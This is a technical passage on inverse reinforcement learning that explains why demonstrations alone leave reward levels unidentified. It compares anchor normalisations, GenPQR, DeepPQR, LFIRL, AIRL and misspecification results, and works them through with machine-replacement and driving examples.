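Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a method on this identity in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between adjusting a reward and training a policy on it, which is slow and can be unstable. Their method, Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL), instead trains a series of neural networks, freezing each one before using it to train the next.

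LFIRL starts with a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise into actions in small steps. During training, the model learns to predict the noise added to an expert's actions. Rescaling that prediction and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the score for the noisy actions. When the noise is small, this approximates the score of the expert's policy.

A second network learns a Q-function whose gradient with respect to the action matches the score. Its training loss also includes a margin term, which penalises the network unless each expert action's value exceeds the values of slightly altered versions by at least a set amount.

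The margin doesn't follow from soft-optimality. At a peak of the expert's density, the score is zero and Q* is nearly flat, so a small change of action should barely lower Q*. Away from a peak, some nearby actions are better than the one the expert took. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a large margin can conflict with the gradient term. The size of the margin also strongly affects their test results. In the smallest maze, a policy trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a margin of 1, but only 57 per cent with 0.5 and 61 per cent with 2.

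The learner must also specify a reference policy, which describes how an expert with no preference between actions would behave. Demonstrations alone are not enough to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. LFIRL subtracts the reference policy's score before matching gradients. In simulated locomotion tasks, changing the reference from a uniform distribution to a Gaussian lowered the return on Swimmer from 285 to 208 and raised it on Hopper from 3,414 to 3,868.

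**Estimating the state value.** With continuous actions, LSE requires an integral that is usually too hard to compute directly. LFIRL samples actions from the reference policy and looks for the number v that minimises the average of

exp(z) - z - 1, where z = (Q(s,a) - v)/tau.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average of exp(z) must equal 1, and solving for v gives tau times the log of the average of exp(Q/tau). This is the soft state value relative to the reference policy. Gumbel regression, a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning, uses the same loss. Here the loss requires no assumption about random shocks, but it does require a second dataset, collected by the reference policy.

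**Choosing an offset.** Chen and colleagues prove that an exact match of the gradients determines Q* only up to a number b(s) for each state. Their proof covers a connected region of actions in which the score is reliable. LFIRL trains another network to supply b(s). It adds b to both the Q-function and the state value, calculates the reward that the Bellman equation then implies for each transition,

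Q(s,a) + b(s) - gamma (V(s') + b(s')),

and makes the average square of this reward small. It also penalises large offsets and pushes the Q-function towards zero in absorbing states, such as the end of a game, where nothing further can happen.

LFIRL refits the state value to the adjusted Q-function, then trains a final network to predict the reward implied by the Bellman equation, with extreme values clipped.

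### Results, and the status of the offset

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a robot arm doing kitchen tasks, a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. They compared it with eight other methods: AIRL, IQ-Learn, ML-IRL, an offline version of ML-IRL, CLARE, ValueDICE, DRAIL and DIFO. The table gives the Pearson correlation between recovered and true rewards, and the training time in hours, which for LFIRL includes training its diffusion policy. The best baseline in each column differs by task.

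| Task | LFIRL hours | Fastest baseline hours | LFIRL correlation | Best baseline correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

LFIRL is clearly faster, but on most tasks it is only slightly more accurate than the best baseline. No single baseline comes close on every task, though, and LFIRL's average correlation is 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the next best average. A well-correlated reward doesn't guarantee a successful policy. Policies trained on LFIRL's rewards succeeded 39 per cent of the time in the medium maze and 31 per cent in the large one.

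The shaping result means that every offset b(s) is consistent with the environment's dynamics, because the reward is unknown and some reward satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for any b(s). Chen and colleagues say that their rule for the offset enforces this consistency, but preferring the smallest average square is a normalisation that picks one reward from a set the demonstrations cannot narrow down.

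The machine example shows how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose we weight each state-action pair by its long-run frequency under the owner's policy and choose the state values that minimise the average squared reward. A worn machine then comes out worth 0.15 more than a good one, even if the owner's true reward makes a good machine worth 10 more.

Absorbing states have a value of zero by definition, but this fixes the level of the values only where the process has already stopped. Skalse and colleagues define shaping with a potential that is zero in terminal states and arbitrary everywhere else.

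Chen and colleagues also found that removing the offset made results worse across the tasks they tested, but this doesn't show that their rule finds the true levels. In the maze and kitchen tests, they trained a new policy on the recovered reward and ran it in the original environment, where shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. With exact estimates and perfect training, a reward with no offset or log pi would have done equally well. The offset must therefore have improved results through its effect on imperfect networks and training.

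The correlations are better evidence about the levels, because shaping changes the correlations. They suggest that a preference for small rewards suits these tasks. It may also suit other tasks in which most steps earn little reward, but a learner would need to know this about a task beforehand.

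## Fixing the level of value in each state

A softmax expert's choices do not determine the state value V*(s) in any state, so recovering the true values requires other information. Econometricians usually assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor. The anchor is often doing nothing, such as staying out of a market, with an assumed reward of zero.

### From one known reward to all the others

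If we know the reward r(s,a0) of the anchor action a0 in every state, along with the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, we can determine Q* and the reward for every state and action. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar and proves it in three steps.

The first step is Hotz-Miller inversion, which gives the difference in Q* between each action and the anchor.

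The second step finds the state values. For the anchor, the softmax rule gives V*(s) = Q*(s,a0) - log pi(a0|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q*(s,a0) = r(s,a0) + gamma E[V*(s') | s,a0]. Combining them,

V*(s) = r(s,a0) + gamma E[V*(s') | s,a0] - log pi(a0|s).

Everything in this equation except V* is known. Like the soft Bellman equation, it is a contraction: each substitution multiplies the distance between any two guesses for V* by at most gamma. It therefore has exactly one bounded solution, provided the anchor's probability stays above some positive minimum so that its logarithm is bounded.

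The third step computes the anchor's Q-value as V*(s) + log pi(a0|s), then adds the differences to get the Q-values of the other actions. The reward is then r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) - gamma E[V*(s') | s,a].

The equation for V* is linear, with no log-sum-exp, because the expert's policy already contains the result of the optimisation. It describes an agent whose only action is the anchor. At each step this agent collects the anchor's reward plus -log pi(a0|s), which equals V*(s) - Q*(s,a0), or how much more it is worth to choose freely than to have to take the anchor. This difference is small when the expert nearly always takes the anchor.

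We can now finish the machine example, in which the owner keeps a good machine with probability 0.8 and a worn one with probability 0.4, and replacing either leads to a good one. Take a discount factor of 0.5 and suppose that replacing earns 0 in both states. The equation for a good machine is

V(good) = 0 + 0.5 V(good) - log 0.2,

so V(good) = 3.219. For a worn machine, V(worn) = 0.5 × 3.219 - log 0.6 = 2.120. If we suppose instead that keeping earns 0, the same steps give different answers:

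| | Replacing earns 0 | Keeping earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a good machine | 3.219 | 1.139 |
| Value of a worn machine | 2.120 | 1.833 |
| Reward for keeping a good machine | 1.936 | 0 |
| Reward for replacing a good machine | 0 | -1.040 |
| Reward for keeping a worn machine | 0.144 | 0 |
| Reward for replacing a worn machine | 0 | 0.752 |

Both sets of rewards produce exactly the owner's behaviour, but they imply opposite rankings of a good machine and a worn one. With replacement as the anchor, the good machine is worth 1.10 more. With keeping as the anchor, the worn machine is worth 0.69 more, because the reward for replacing it is 0.752, while the reward for replacing a good machine is −1.040.

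The rewards also depend on the discount factor, gamma, which a single log doesn't determine. With replacement as the anchor, the reward for keeping a worn machine rises from -0.405 when gamma is 0 to 0.144 when it is 0.5 and 0.583 when it is 0.9.

### Bus engines in Madison

The best-known example of an anchor comes from John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Rust used ten years of monthly records of mileage and engine replacements to study Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The state is a bus's mileage since its last new engine. Each month Zurcher either kept the engine, at a running cost that could rise with mileage, or replaced it.

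Replacement makes a convenient anchor because it leads to the same place from every state. Whatever the old engine's mileage, the bus leaves the workshop with a new one. If replacement also costs the same at every mileage, we can subtract the anchor equation for mileage y from the one for mileage x, and everything cancels except the choice probabilities:

V(x) - V(y) = log pi(replace|y) - log pi(replace|x).

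Suppose a manager replaces 1 per cent of engines a month at a low mileage and 5 per cent at a high one. The low-mileage engine is then worth log 5 (about 1.61) more than the high-mileage one, in units of the shocks' scale.

The size of the replacement cost doesn't affect this comparison. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes Rust's model as setting the replacement reward to zero. In Rust's own specification, the replacement cost is an unknown constant that he estimated, and the running cost of a new engine is zero. The two conventions differ only by a constant added to every reward, and both assume that replacement costs the same at any mileage. If the company could sell lightly used engines, replacing one would cost less, and an analyst who ignored this would understate how much more a low-mileage engine is worth than a high-mileage one.

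Rust estimated the reward without using the anchor equation. He wrote the reward as a function with a few unknown parameters, solved the soft Bellman equation for each candidate set of parameter values, and kept the set that made Zurcher's choices most likely. This is feasible when the state is a single number, but Kang notes that the computation needed to solve the equation on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

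### DeepPQR

Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, turned the anchor theorem into an algorithm for larger problems. DeepPQR estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward in that order, using neural networks:

1. Fit the expert's policy. Geng and colleagues use an adversarial method, but any method that estimates action probabilities will do.
2. Select the log entries in which the expert took the anchor. Fit a function to the targets r(s,a0) + gamma (Q(s',a0) - log pi(a0|s')), recompute the targets with the new function, and repeat. Adding the differences in log-probability then gives the Q-values of the other actions.
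3. Using all the entries, fit a regression that predicts the value of the next state from the current state and action. Subtract gamma times this prediction from the Q-function to get the reward.

Geng and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true Q-function and reward exactly if the policy and the transitions are known. When the learner has to estimate them, the network's errors in the second step grow by a factor proportional to 1/(1 - gamma). Ordinary fitted Q-iteration has the square of that factor in its comparable bound because it solves a problem with many actions. An error of at most e in the log-policy adds at most 2e/(1 - gamma) to the reward error, which is 20e when gamma is 0.9. This guarantee requires the log-policy to be accurate for every state and action, including actions the expert rarely takes.

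In simulations with up to 40 state variables, DeepPQR estimated rewards more accurately than three other methods. But its Q-function was poor early in training because it is the sum of three networks' outputs, so their errors add up too.

Geng and colleagues also applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines' decisions about whether to enter each of 1,770 markets between pairs of American cities. They used staying out as the anchor and set its reward to zero. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible because a hub lowers the cost of serving connecting routes. The estimated rewards also predicted the airlines' decisions better than a model with linear rewards did. But this accuracy doesn't show that staying out earns zero, because other anchors would imply the same decisions.

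When Geng and colleagues simulated raising the number of non-stop competitors in each market from 5 to 9, most airlines became less likely to enter, as economists would expect, but American Airlines became more likely to enter. Geng and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as unrecorded demand, attracts American and its competitors to the same markets. An anchor fixes the level of the reward but doesn't correct for missing state variables.

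### GenPQR

A single anchor is awkward if the expert rarely chooses it, if actions are continuous or if no action has an obvious reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a more general method, GenPQR, which needs only a known weighted average of the rewards in each state:

sum over a of mu(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The analyst chooses the weights mu(a|s), which add up to 1 in each state, and supplies the weighted average reward g(s). Putting all the weight on one action sets that action's reward to g(s), as an ordinary anchor does. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state average zero.

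This condition also determines the reward. Every reward that explains the policy has the form log pi(a|s) + V(s) - gamma E[V(s')]. Averaging it with the weights mu, setting the result equal to g(s) and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) - sum over a of mu(a|s) log pi(a|s) + gamma E_mu[V(s')],

where E_mu averages over the next state when the weights mu choose the action. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a policy mu whose reward is g(s) - log pi(a|s), so it has exactly one bounded solution.

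GenPQR solves an equivalent equation for a function of states and actions:

Q(s,a) = log pi(a|s) - g(s) + gamma E[sum over b of mu(b|s') Q(s',b)].

The theorem states that exactly one bounded reward satisfies the normalisation and explains the policy, and that it is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - sum over b of mu(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The Q in these two formulas is an auxiliary function, not the expert's Q*. Q*(s,a) equals log pi(a|s) minus the weighted average of Q in that state. In the machine example, with replacement as the anchor, the auxiliary function is -3.219 for replacing a good machine and -1.283 for keeping it. The difference is 1.936, the reward found earlier. Subtracting the weighted average, -3.219, from log 0.8 gives a Q* of 2.996.

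With equal weights and a zero average, keeping the machine earns 0.744 when it is good and -0.152 when it is worn, while replacing it earns -0.744 and 0.152, respectively. A good machine is now worth 0.20 more than a worn one.

The learner first trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and uses the logarithm of the predicted probabilities as an estimate of log pi. Fitted Q-evaluation then solves the equation for Q by repeated regression, with log pi - g in place of the missing reward. The final formula needs no further fitting. Unlike DeepPQR's second step, the regressions use every entry in the dataset and can share information between actions.

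**The error bound.** With n log entries and enough rounds of regression, the root-mean-square error of the recovered reward over the demonstrated states and actions is at most of the order of

[C / (1 - gamma)] × [e + sqrt(d_Q/n) + sqrt(d_pi/(p n))],

ignoring logarithmic factors. The terms have the following meanings:

- C measures how well the demonstrations cover the actions favoured by mu and the states they lead to.
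- e is the error that remains because the regression's function class may not contain the targets it has to fit, even with unlimited data.
- d_Q and d_pi measure the complexity of the function classes for the regression and the policy, so richer classes need more data.
- p is a lower bound on the true and estimated probabilities of every action. If it is 0.01, the policy term is ten times as large as it would be without p, because small errors in a small probability cause large errors in its logarithm.

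The starting guess adds another error, which shrinks by a factor of gamma with each round of regression. Unlike DeepPQR's guarantee, this one bounds the average error in the log-policy rather than the largest, and it doesn't depend on a particular kind of neural network.

**Simulations.** The first experiment gave DeepPQR and GenPQR the same estimated policy in a task with five actions, one of which truly earned zero. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered rewards, averaged over 100 runs:

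| Trajectories | Share of choices that were the anchor | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when the log contains few anchor choices. In a separate test with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the number of anchor choices from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

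GenPQR's error also depends on the choice of estimators. In the simulation described earlier, the error was 0.63 with an adversarial policy estimate and 0.37 with behavioural cloning. With boosted decision trees instead of a neural network in the regression step, it was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79.

Another experiment, with 20 actions, estimated the normalisation from data. It took the average reward g(s) in each state from a second set of records, which contained states and noisy rewards but no actions, and used the expert's action probabilities as the weights. With 100 trajectories of these extra records, the method was about as accurate as GenPQR with a zero anchor. With 5,000, its error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with the zero anchor and 2.253 for DeepPQR.

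All these simulations used a normalisation that was correct by construction. They are good evidence that GenPQR estimates rewards well when the normalisation is correct, but they don't measure how much an incorrect one harms the estimates.

### The hidden normalisation in Deep Inverse Q-learning

Some algorithms choose a normalisation without stating it. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, assume an expert whose softmax rule has Q_opt in the exponent. For each action a in a state, they define eta(a) as log pi(a|s) minus the discounted value of the best action at the next state. They then require every reward in the state to satisfy

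r(s,a) = eta(a) + the average over the other actions b of [r(s,b) - eta(b)].

Adding the same number to every reward in the state leaves all these equations true. With n actions, only n - 1 of the equations are independent, so they have infinitely many solutions. Kalweit and colleagues prove that a solution always exists and suggest finding one with a method such as least squares.

When there is more than one exact solution, standard least-squares solvers return the one with the smallest sum of squares. Here, that is the solution whose rewards add up to zero in each state. The solver therefore implicitly applies GenPQR's normalisation rule, with equal weights and a zero average, to an expert who follows Q_opt instead of Q*.

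Kalweit and colleagues state that their method can recover the true reward function in closed form, but with this solver it can do so only if the true rewards average zero across the actions in every state. A reward that depends only on the state is the same for every action, so it meets this condition only if it is zero everywhere.

The version that learns from individual log entries doesn't apply this rule consistently, because it updates the reward for one action at a time. Suppose a state has two actions, eta is 1 higher for the first, and both rewards start at zero. Fully updating the first action's reward first gives rewards of 1 and 0, while starting with the second gives 0 and -1. Both pairs satisfy the equations, so the level depends on the order of the data.

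The experiments don't reveal the problem because they used the original environment, where the level of value in each state doesn't affect which policy is best. On a 32-by-32 grid called Objectworld, the policy computed from the learned reward was only 0.09 worse than the expert's in expected value, compared with 11.58 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and training took under two minutes instead of eight hours.

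In a driving simulator, an agent trained on the learned reward performed much better than one trained for just as long on the true reward. Kalweit and colleagues suggest that the learned reward already contains long-term information. That could make the learned reward more useful for training, but it also suggests that the method did not recover the immediate reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

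Instead of fixing part of the reward, a learner can restrict its form. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, usually assumes that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. It trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier to tell the policy's transitions from the expert's. The classifier gives each transition the score

R(s) + gamma h(s') - h(s),

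where R is meant to become the reward and h the state value. If the policy matches the expert and the classifier can do no better than guess, the score equals log pi(a|s). This is the soft advantage, which ordinary behavioural cloning also estimates. Separating the reward from the state values therefore depends on the restriction, not on the adversarial training.

Kang proves that R equals the true reward up to a constant under the following conditions:

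- The true reward and R depend only on the state.
- Each action leads to a single, certain next state.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and the states are connected. To check this, link two states whenever the same state can lead to both in one step. A chain of links must join every pair.
- Training reaches the equilibrium exactly, for every possible transition.

Suppose two versions of R and h give the same scores, and let D(s) be the difference between the two versions of h. The two versions of R must then differ by D(s) - gamma D(s'). Since R doesn't depend on the action, D must be the same at every state that can follow s. The links extend this equality to all states, so D is constant.

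Connectivity fails, for example, when a robot on a chessboard has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each square then leads only to squares of the other colour, so no link joins black and white squares. We can raise the reward on every black square by 1 and lower it on every white square by gamma without changing the robot's behaviour. Letting the robot stay where it is removes the problem, because a black square can then lead to both colours.

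When transitions are random, the score depends on where an action happened to lead, so the classifier may be unable to match log pi(a|s), which doesn't. Replacing h(s') with its expected value removes the mismatch. But the reward is still ambiguous if some non-constant function of the state has the same expected value at the next state under every action.

The machine meets the conditions on transitions, but no state-only reward explains its owner's choices. From either state, keeping leads to a worn machine and replacing leads to a good one. If the reward depended only on the state, the difference in value between keeping and replacing would therefore be the same in both states, but the differences are 1.386 and -0.405. Demonstrations can thus show that the assumption of a state-only reward is wrong, which a log from one environment can never do for an anchor.

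When this assumption is false, the recovered reward can be inaccurate. In the GenPQR simulations, where rewards depended on actions, the state reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had a correlation of -0.01 with the true reward.

### More than one environment

A second set of demonstrations can take the place of an assumption about the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal experts who have the same reward function but different discount factors or transitions. Let V and V2 be their state values, with gamma2, E2 and pi2 for the second expert's discount factor, expectation and policy. Subtracting one expert's equation from the other's removes the reward:

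log pi(a|s) - log pi2(a|s) = gamma E[V(s')] - gamma2 E2[V2(s')] - V(s) + V2(s).

The left-hand side is observable. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 linear equations in 20 unknown state values. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if two sets of state values, one for each environment, can produce the same shaping terms only when at least one set is constant. If the environments meet this condition and some reward explains both policies, the policies determine that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same condition.

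The two anchors imply different choices for a second machine owner who has the same rewards but ignores the future entirely. If replacing truly earns 0, this owner keeps a good machine 87 per cent of the time and a worn one 54 per cent. If keeping truly earns 0, the figures are 74 and 32 per cent. Both anchors fit the first owner's log equally well, but comparing these figures with the second owner's log can rule out at least one of them.

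A single expert can supply the same information if the task has a deadline and the reward doesn't change over time. In the last period, the owner's choices reflect only immediate rewards and any known final payment. One period earlier, they also reflect the value of entering the last period with a good or worn machine. Cao and colleagues prove that such choices can determine the reward up to a constant if there is a time at which the expert could be in any of the states, and if the available actions vary enough in how long they keep the expert in each state.

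These methods need environments or deadlines that produce substantially different equations. If two owners have discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49, their equations are almost the same, and small errors in the estimated frequencies cause large errors in the values. The experts must also have the same reward. If the short-sighted owner dislikes worn machines more, the learner will wrongly attribute the effect of that dislike to the shorter horizon.

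### Is an anchor only a normalisation?

The anchor assumption restricts the reward, but not the behaviour that the model can explain. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, there is a reward with a zero anchor that explains it. Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent, which is correct as a claim about behaviour. We can calculate what happens when the true reward doesn't satisfy the assumption.

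Suppose that an analyst sets the anchor's reward to zero everywhere, although its true reward varies between states. Let W(s) be the true return from taking the anchor forever, starting in s. It satisfies

W(s) = r(s,a0) + gamma E[W(s') | s,a0].

Subtracting this from the equation for V* shows that the analyst will find V*(s) - W(s) instead of V*(s). Every Q-value in the state is wrong by the same amount, and the recovered reward for an action a is

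r(s,a) + gamma E[W(s') | s,a] - W(s).

The recovered reward for an action a is how much more the expert would earn by taking a once and the anchor forever after than by taking the anchor from the start. This difference is meaningful, but it isn't the immediate reward. For example, suppose replacing a machine actually earns 0, but the analyst assumes that keeping it earns 0. Keeping a worn machine forever is worth 0.288, while replacing it once and keeping the new machine forever is worth 1.040. The analyst will report the difference, 0.752, as the reward for replacing a worn machine.

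If the anchor earns the same amount k in every state, W is the same everywhere and each recovered reward is wrong by exactly k. Setting the anchor to zero is then harmless for most purposes. This error still matters when judging whether the activity is worthwhile at all, or when the agent can choose when to stop, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes how attractive it is to continue.

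With 10 states, an anchor supplies 10 numbers. Only one of these, their common level, is a harmless convention. The other nine are factual claims about how the anchor's reward differs between states. If these claims are false, comparisons that need no anchor still hold, but any conclusion that depends on the levels is unreliable, such as one that treats the rewards as costs or profits.

Whether the claims are plausible depends on the anchor. An airline that has never served a route earns nothing from it, whatever the route is like, but leaving a route it already serves may involve costs that vary from city to city. In medicine, giving "no treatment" a reward of zero in every state would mean that an untreated day is as good for a patient with a heart attack as for one with a cold. If a hospital has records of how patients fared under standard care, GenPQR can use those outcomes instead to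 set the level for each kind of patient.

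## When the expert is only near-optimal

Every method described so far treats differences in action frequencies as differences in Q*. This is correct only if the expert chooses by the softmax rule with Q* in the exponent, and a good fit can't confirm that it does. Every policy that gives each action positive probability has a reward that fits it, as Skalse and Abate note, so a learner can fit a careless expert, a misinformed expert and a soft-optimal expert equally well. The recovered reward is still well defined when the expert isn't soft-optimal, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, but it may not be the expert's own, and its meaning depends on how the expert departs from the softmax rule.

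### A wrong temperature

Suppose the expert's temperature is 2 and the learner assumes it is 1. The log-ratio of two actions' probabilities is half the difference in their values, so the learner halves every difference. For example, two roads whose values differ by 4 appear to differ by 2. The recovered differences are correct up to this constant factor.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes the wrong temperature still finds a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, whether the expert's exponent contains Q* or Q_opt. They also prove that any other error in either model can change this order.

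The unit matters if the learner combines the recovered differences with a quantity measured on another scale. For example, if the recovered differences are half their true size and the learner uses the known cost of replacing a machine, 6, as the anchor, the result mixes halved differences with a full-sized cost. The ranking of policies stays the same in the original environment, where the anchor affects only the shaping term, but predictions about a changed environment can be wrong.

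The same temperature must also apply to every choice in the log. Suppose two drivers with the same preferences contribute equally to a log, one with a temperature of 1 and the other with a temperature of 4. At the last junction of a trip, where only the immediate reward matters, a value difference of 4 produces a pooled log-ratio of 1.79, and a difference of 1 produces 0.60. The larger difference therefore appears to be about three times the smaller one instead of four. A single driver who concentrates harder at dangerous junctions causes a similar distortion.

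### A wrong discount factor

The learner's discount factor doesn't affect the recovered differences in Q* within a state. It does matter when the learner fixes the level of Q* in each state or calculates the reward, and the right value is hard to establish. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that studies of how people discount future rewards produce a fairly wide range of estimates.

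Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a reward that ranks policies similarly, as they had presumed it would. They had already proved that a learner needs the correct discount factor to guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. To measure the distance between two rewards, they remove the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping terms, then rescale what remains to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance. The distance ranges from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect the next state. They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities.

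In the machine example, a small error in the discount factor can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner calculates the reward with 0.89 and a normalisation that makes a good machine worth 1,000 more than a worn one. If someone then plans with this reward at the correct 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Each replacement earns an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the best policy under this reward is to replace the machine in every period. Under the owner's true reward, that was the worst of the four policies compared earlier.

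A learner who also plans with a discount factor of 0.89 avoids this problem. The shaping terms then cancel, leaving the ranking that log pi gives at 0.89, which is close to the ranking at 0.9. The problem can arise when the learner uses the recovered reward with a different discount factor or in a different environment. The theorem also describes the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might exclude such cases, provided that the set still contains the true reward.

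With little data, a learner may do better with a discount factor that is too low. Xu and colleagues study this for a deterministic, optimal expert with discount factor gamma_0 and rewards between 0 and R_max. The learner observes N choices and uses a discount factor gamma_h no higher than gamma_0. With probability at least 1 - delta, the learned policy loses at most

[2 R_max / (1 - gamma_h)^2] × sqrt(log(|S| |Pi| / (2 delta)) / (2N)) + R_max (gamma_0 - gamma_h) / [(1 - gamma_0)(1 - gamma_h)],

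where |S| is the number of states and |Pi| is the number of policies that some allowed reward makes optimal at gamma_h. The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the cost of planning too short-sightedly. If gamma_0 is 0.95, lowering gamma_h from 0.95 to 0.9 divides the factor in front of the square root by four. But it also raises the second term from zero to 10 R_max, which is half the largest possible return.

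Xu and colleagues also argue that |Pi| grows with the horizon, so a short horizon reduces overfitting. This argument requires some restriction on the reward, because any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor under a reward for taking that policy's actions. In experiments on four tasks, they chose the discount factor by cross-validation, and the results supported their analysis. A Q-function learned with a short horizon may help a learner imitate the expert, but it gives too little weight to distant rewards that the expert took into account.

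### Random errors that ignore the stakes

If a driver accidentally takes the wrong exit at one turn in twenty, regardless of how much the choice matters, the learner will recover a value difference of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 at every junction with two exits. The sign of this difference correctly shows which road is better, but its size depends only on how often the driver makes a mistake.

Skalse and Abate consider a learner who assumes that the expert chooses actions by a softmax of Q_opt, and an expert who gives every action positive probability. They prove that the recovered reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward if and only if the expert's most likely actions in every state are the optimal ones.

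The guarantee doesn't extend to a learner who puts Q* in the exponent. Suppose a tired driver takes the better road 60 per cent of the time at every junction. At the first junction, the right road is better and leads to a second junction, while the left road has no further junctions. If the learner plans with log pi as the reward and a discount factor of 0.9, turning right and then taking the better exit scores log 0.6 + 0.9 log 0.6, or -0.97. Turning left scores log 0.4, or -0.92, so the learner chooses the worse road. In the soft-optimal model, part of the right road's value comes from the entropy bonus at the second junction. The learner removes that bonus when planning, although it never influenced this driver.

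Small errors in the estimated policy can also reverse the inferred preferences of an expert who is almost indifferent. For example, if a driver takes the motorway 50.1 per cent of the time but the estimate is 49.9 per cent, the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. But the distance they use to measure error does not depend on the strength of a preference, so mistaking a very slight preference for its opposite counts as the largest possible error, even though acting on the mistaken preference would lose little return.

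### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose the motorway is worth 2 more than the back road, but the driver's map wrongly shows a toll that would cancel this advantage. At temperature 1, a well-informed driver would take the motorway 88 per cent of the time, but this driver takes it half the time. The learner infers that the roads are equally good, so its recovered reward for the motorway is 2 too low. The recovered Q-function describes the values the driver expected from the roads rather than their true values. A route planner that used it would treat the roads as equal even after someone corrected the map.

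A longer log of the same trips wouldn't reveal the mistake. A learner also can't recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset by favouring the simplest combination of the two, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

Several kinds of outside evidence could separate a mistake from a preference:

- **Corrected information.** If the driver starts taking the motorway 88 per cent of the time after seeing an accurate map, the earlier behaviour came from a false belief.
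- **Other environments.** A general dislike of motorways should also appear on other motorways, whereas an error on the map affects only one. But this test can't detect a mistake that the driver makes everywhere, such as overestimating every toll.
- **Measured outcomes.** Journey times, costs or the driver's own ratings provide information about the reward that doesn't depend on the driver's choices.
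- **Tasks with known rewards.** Watching the driver in a game with a known score can reveal a pattern of mistakes. The learner must then assume that the same pattern applies on the road.

### Experts of known quality

Knowing how well different experts perform can also narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a racing team that has data from professionals, test drivers and trainees. They assume that one expert is optimal and that the learner knows, for each of the others, an upper bound xi on how far their return falls below the optimal return from any starting state.

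The optimal expert's demonstrations put no upper limit on the gap g(s,a), the return lost by taking an unchosen action a once. A weaker expert's total loss is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of the actions it takes, so the bound on its loss gives

E[g(s_0,a_0) + gamma g(s_1,a_1) + gamma^2 g(s_2,a_2) + ...] <= xi.

All the gaps are non-negative, so each is at most xi divided by the probability that the weaker expert takes that action in that state. A gap could otherwise be as large as 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If a second driver always turns right and loses at most 0.5, the gap for turning right is at most 0.5, which is low enough to rule out a collapsed bridge but not a slightly slower road. If the driver turns right only one time in ten, the limit is 5.

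A weaker expert adds information only if it behaves differently from the optimal one, and actions that no expert takes are limited only by the range of the rewards. The method also gives only upper limits, so a reward of zero everywhere always remains possible. Estimating the smaller set of possible rewards can take more data, especially when the weaker experts choose at random among many actions. Poiani and colleagues prove that sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy when the weaker experts' losses are small enough.

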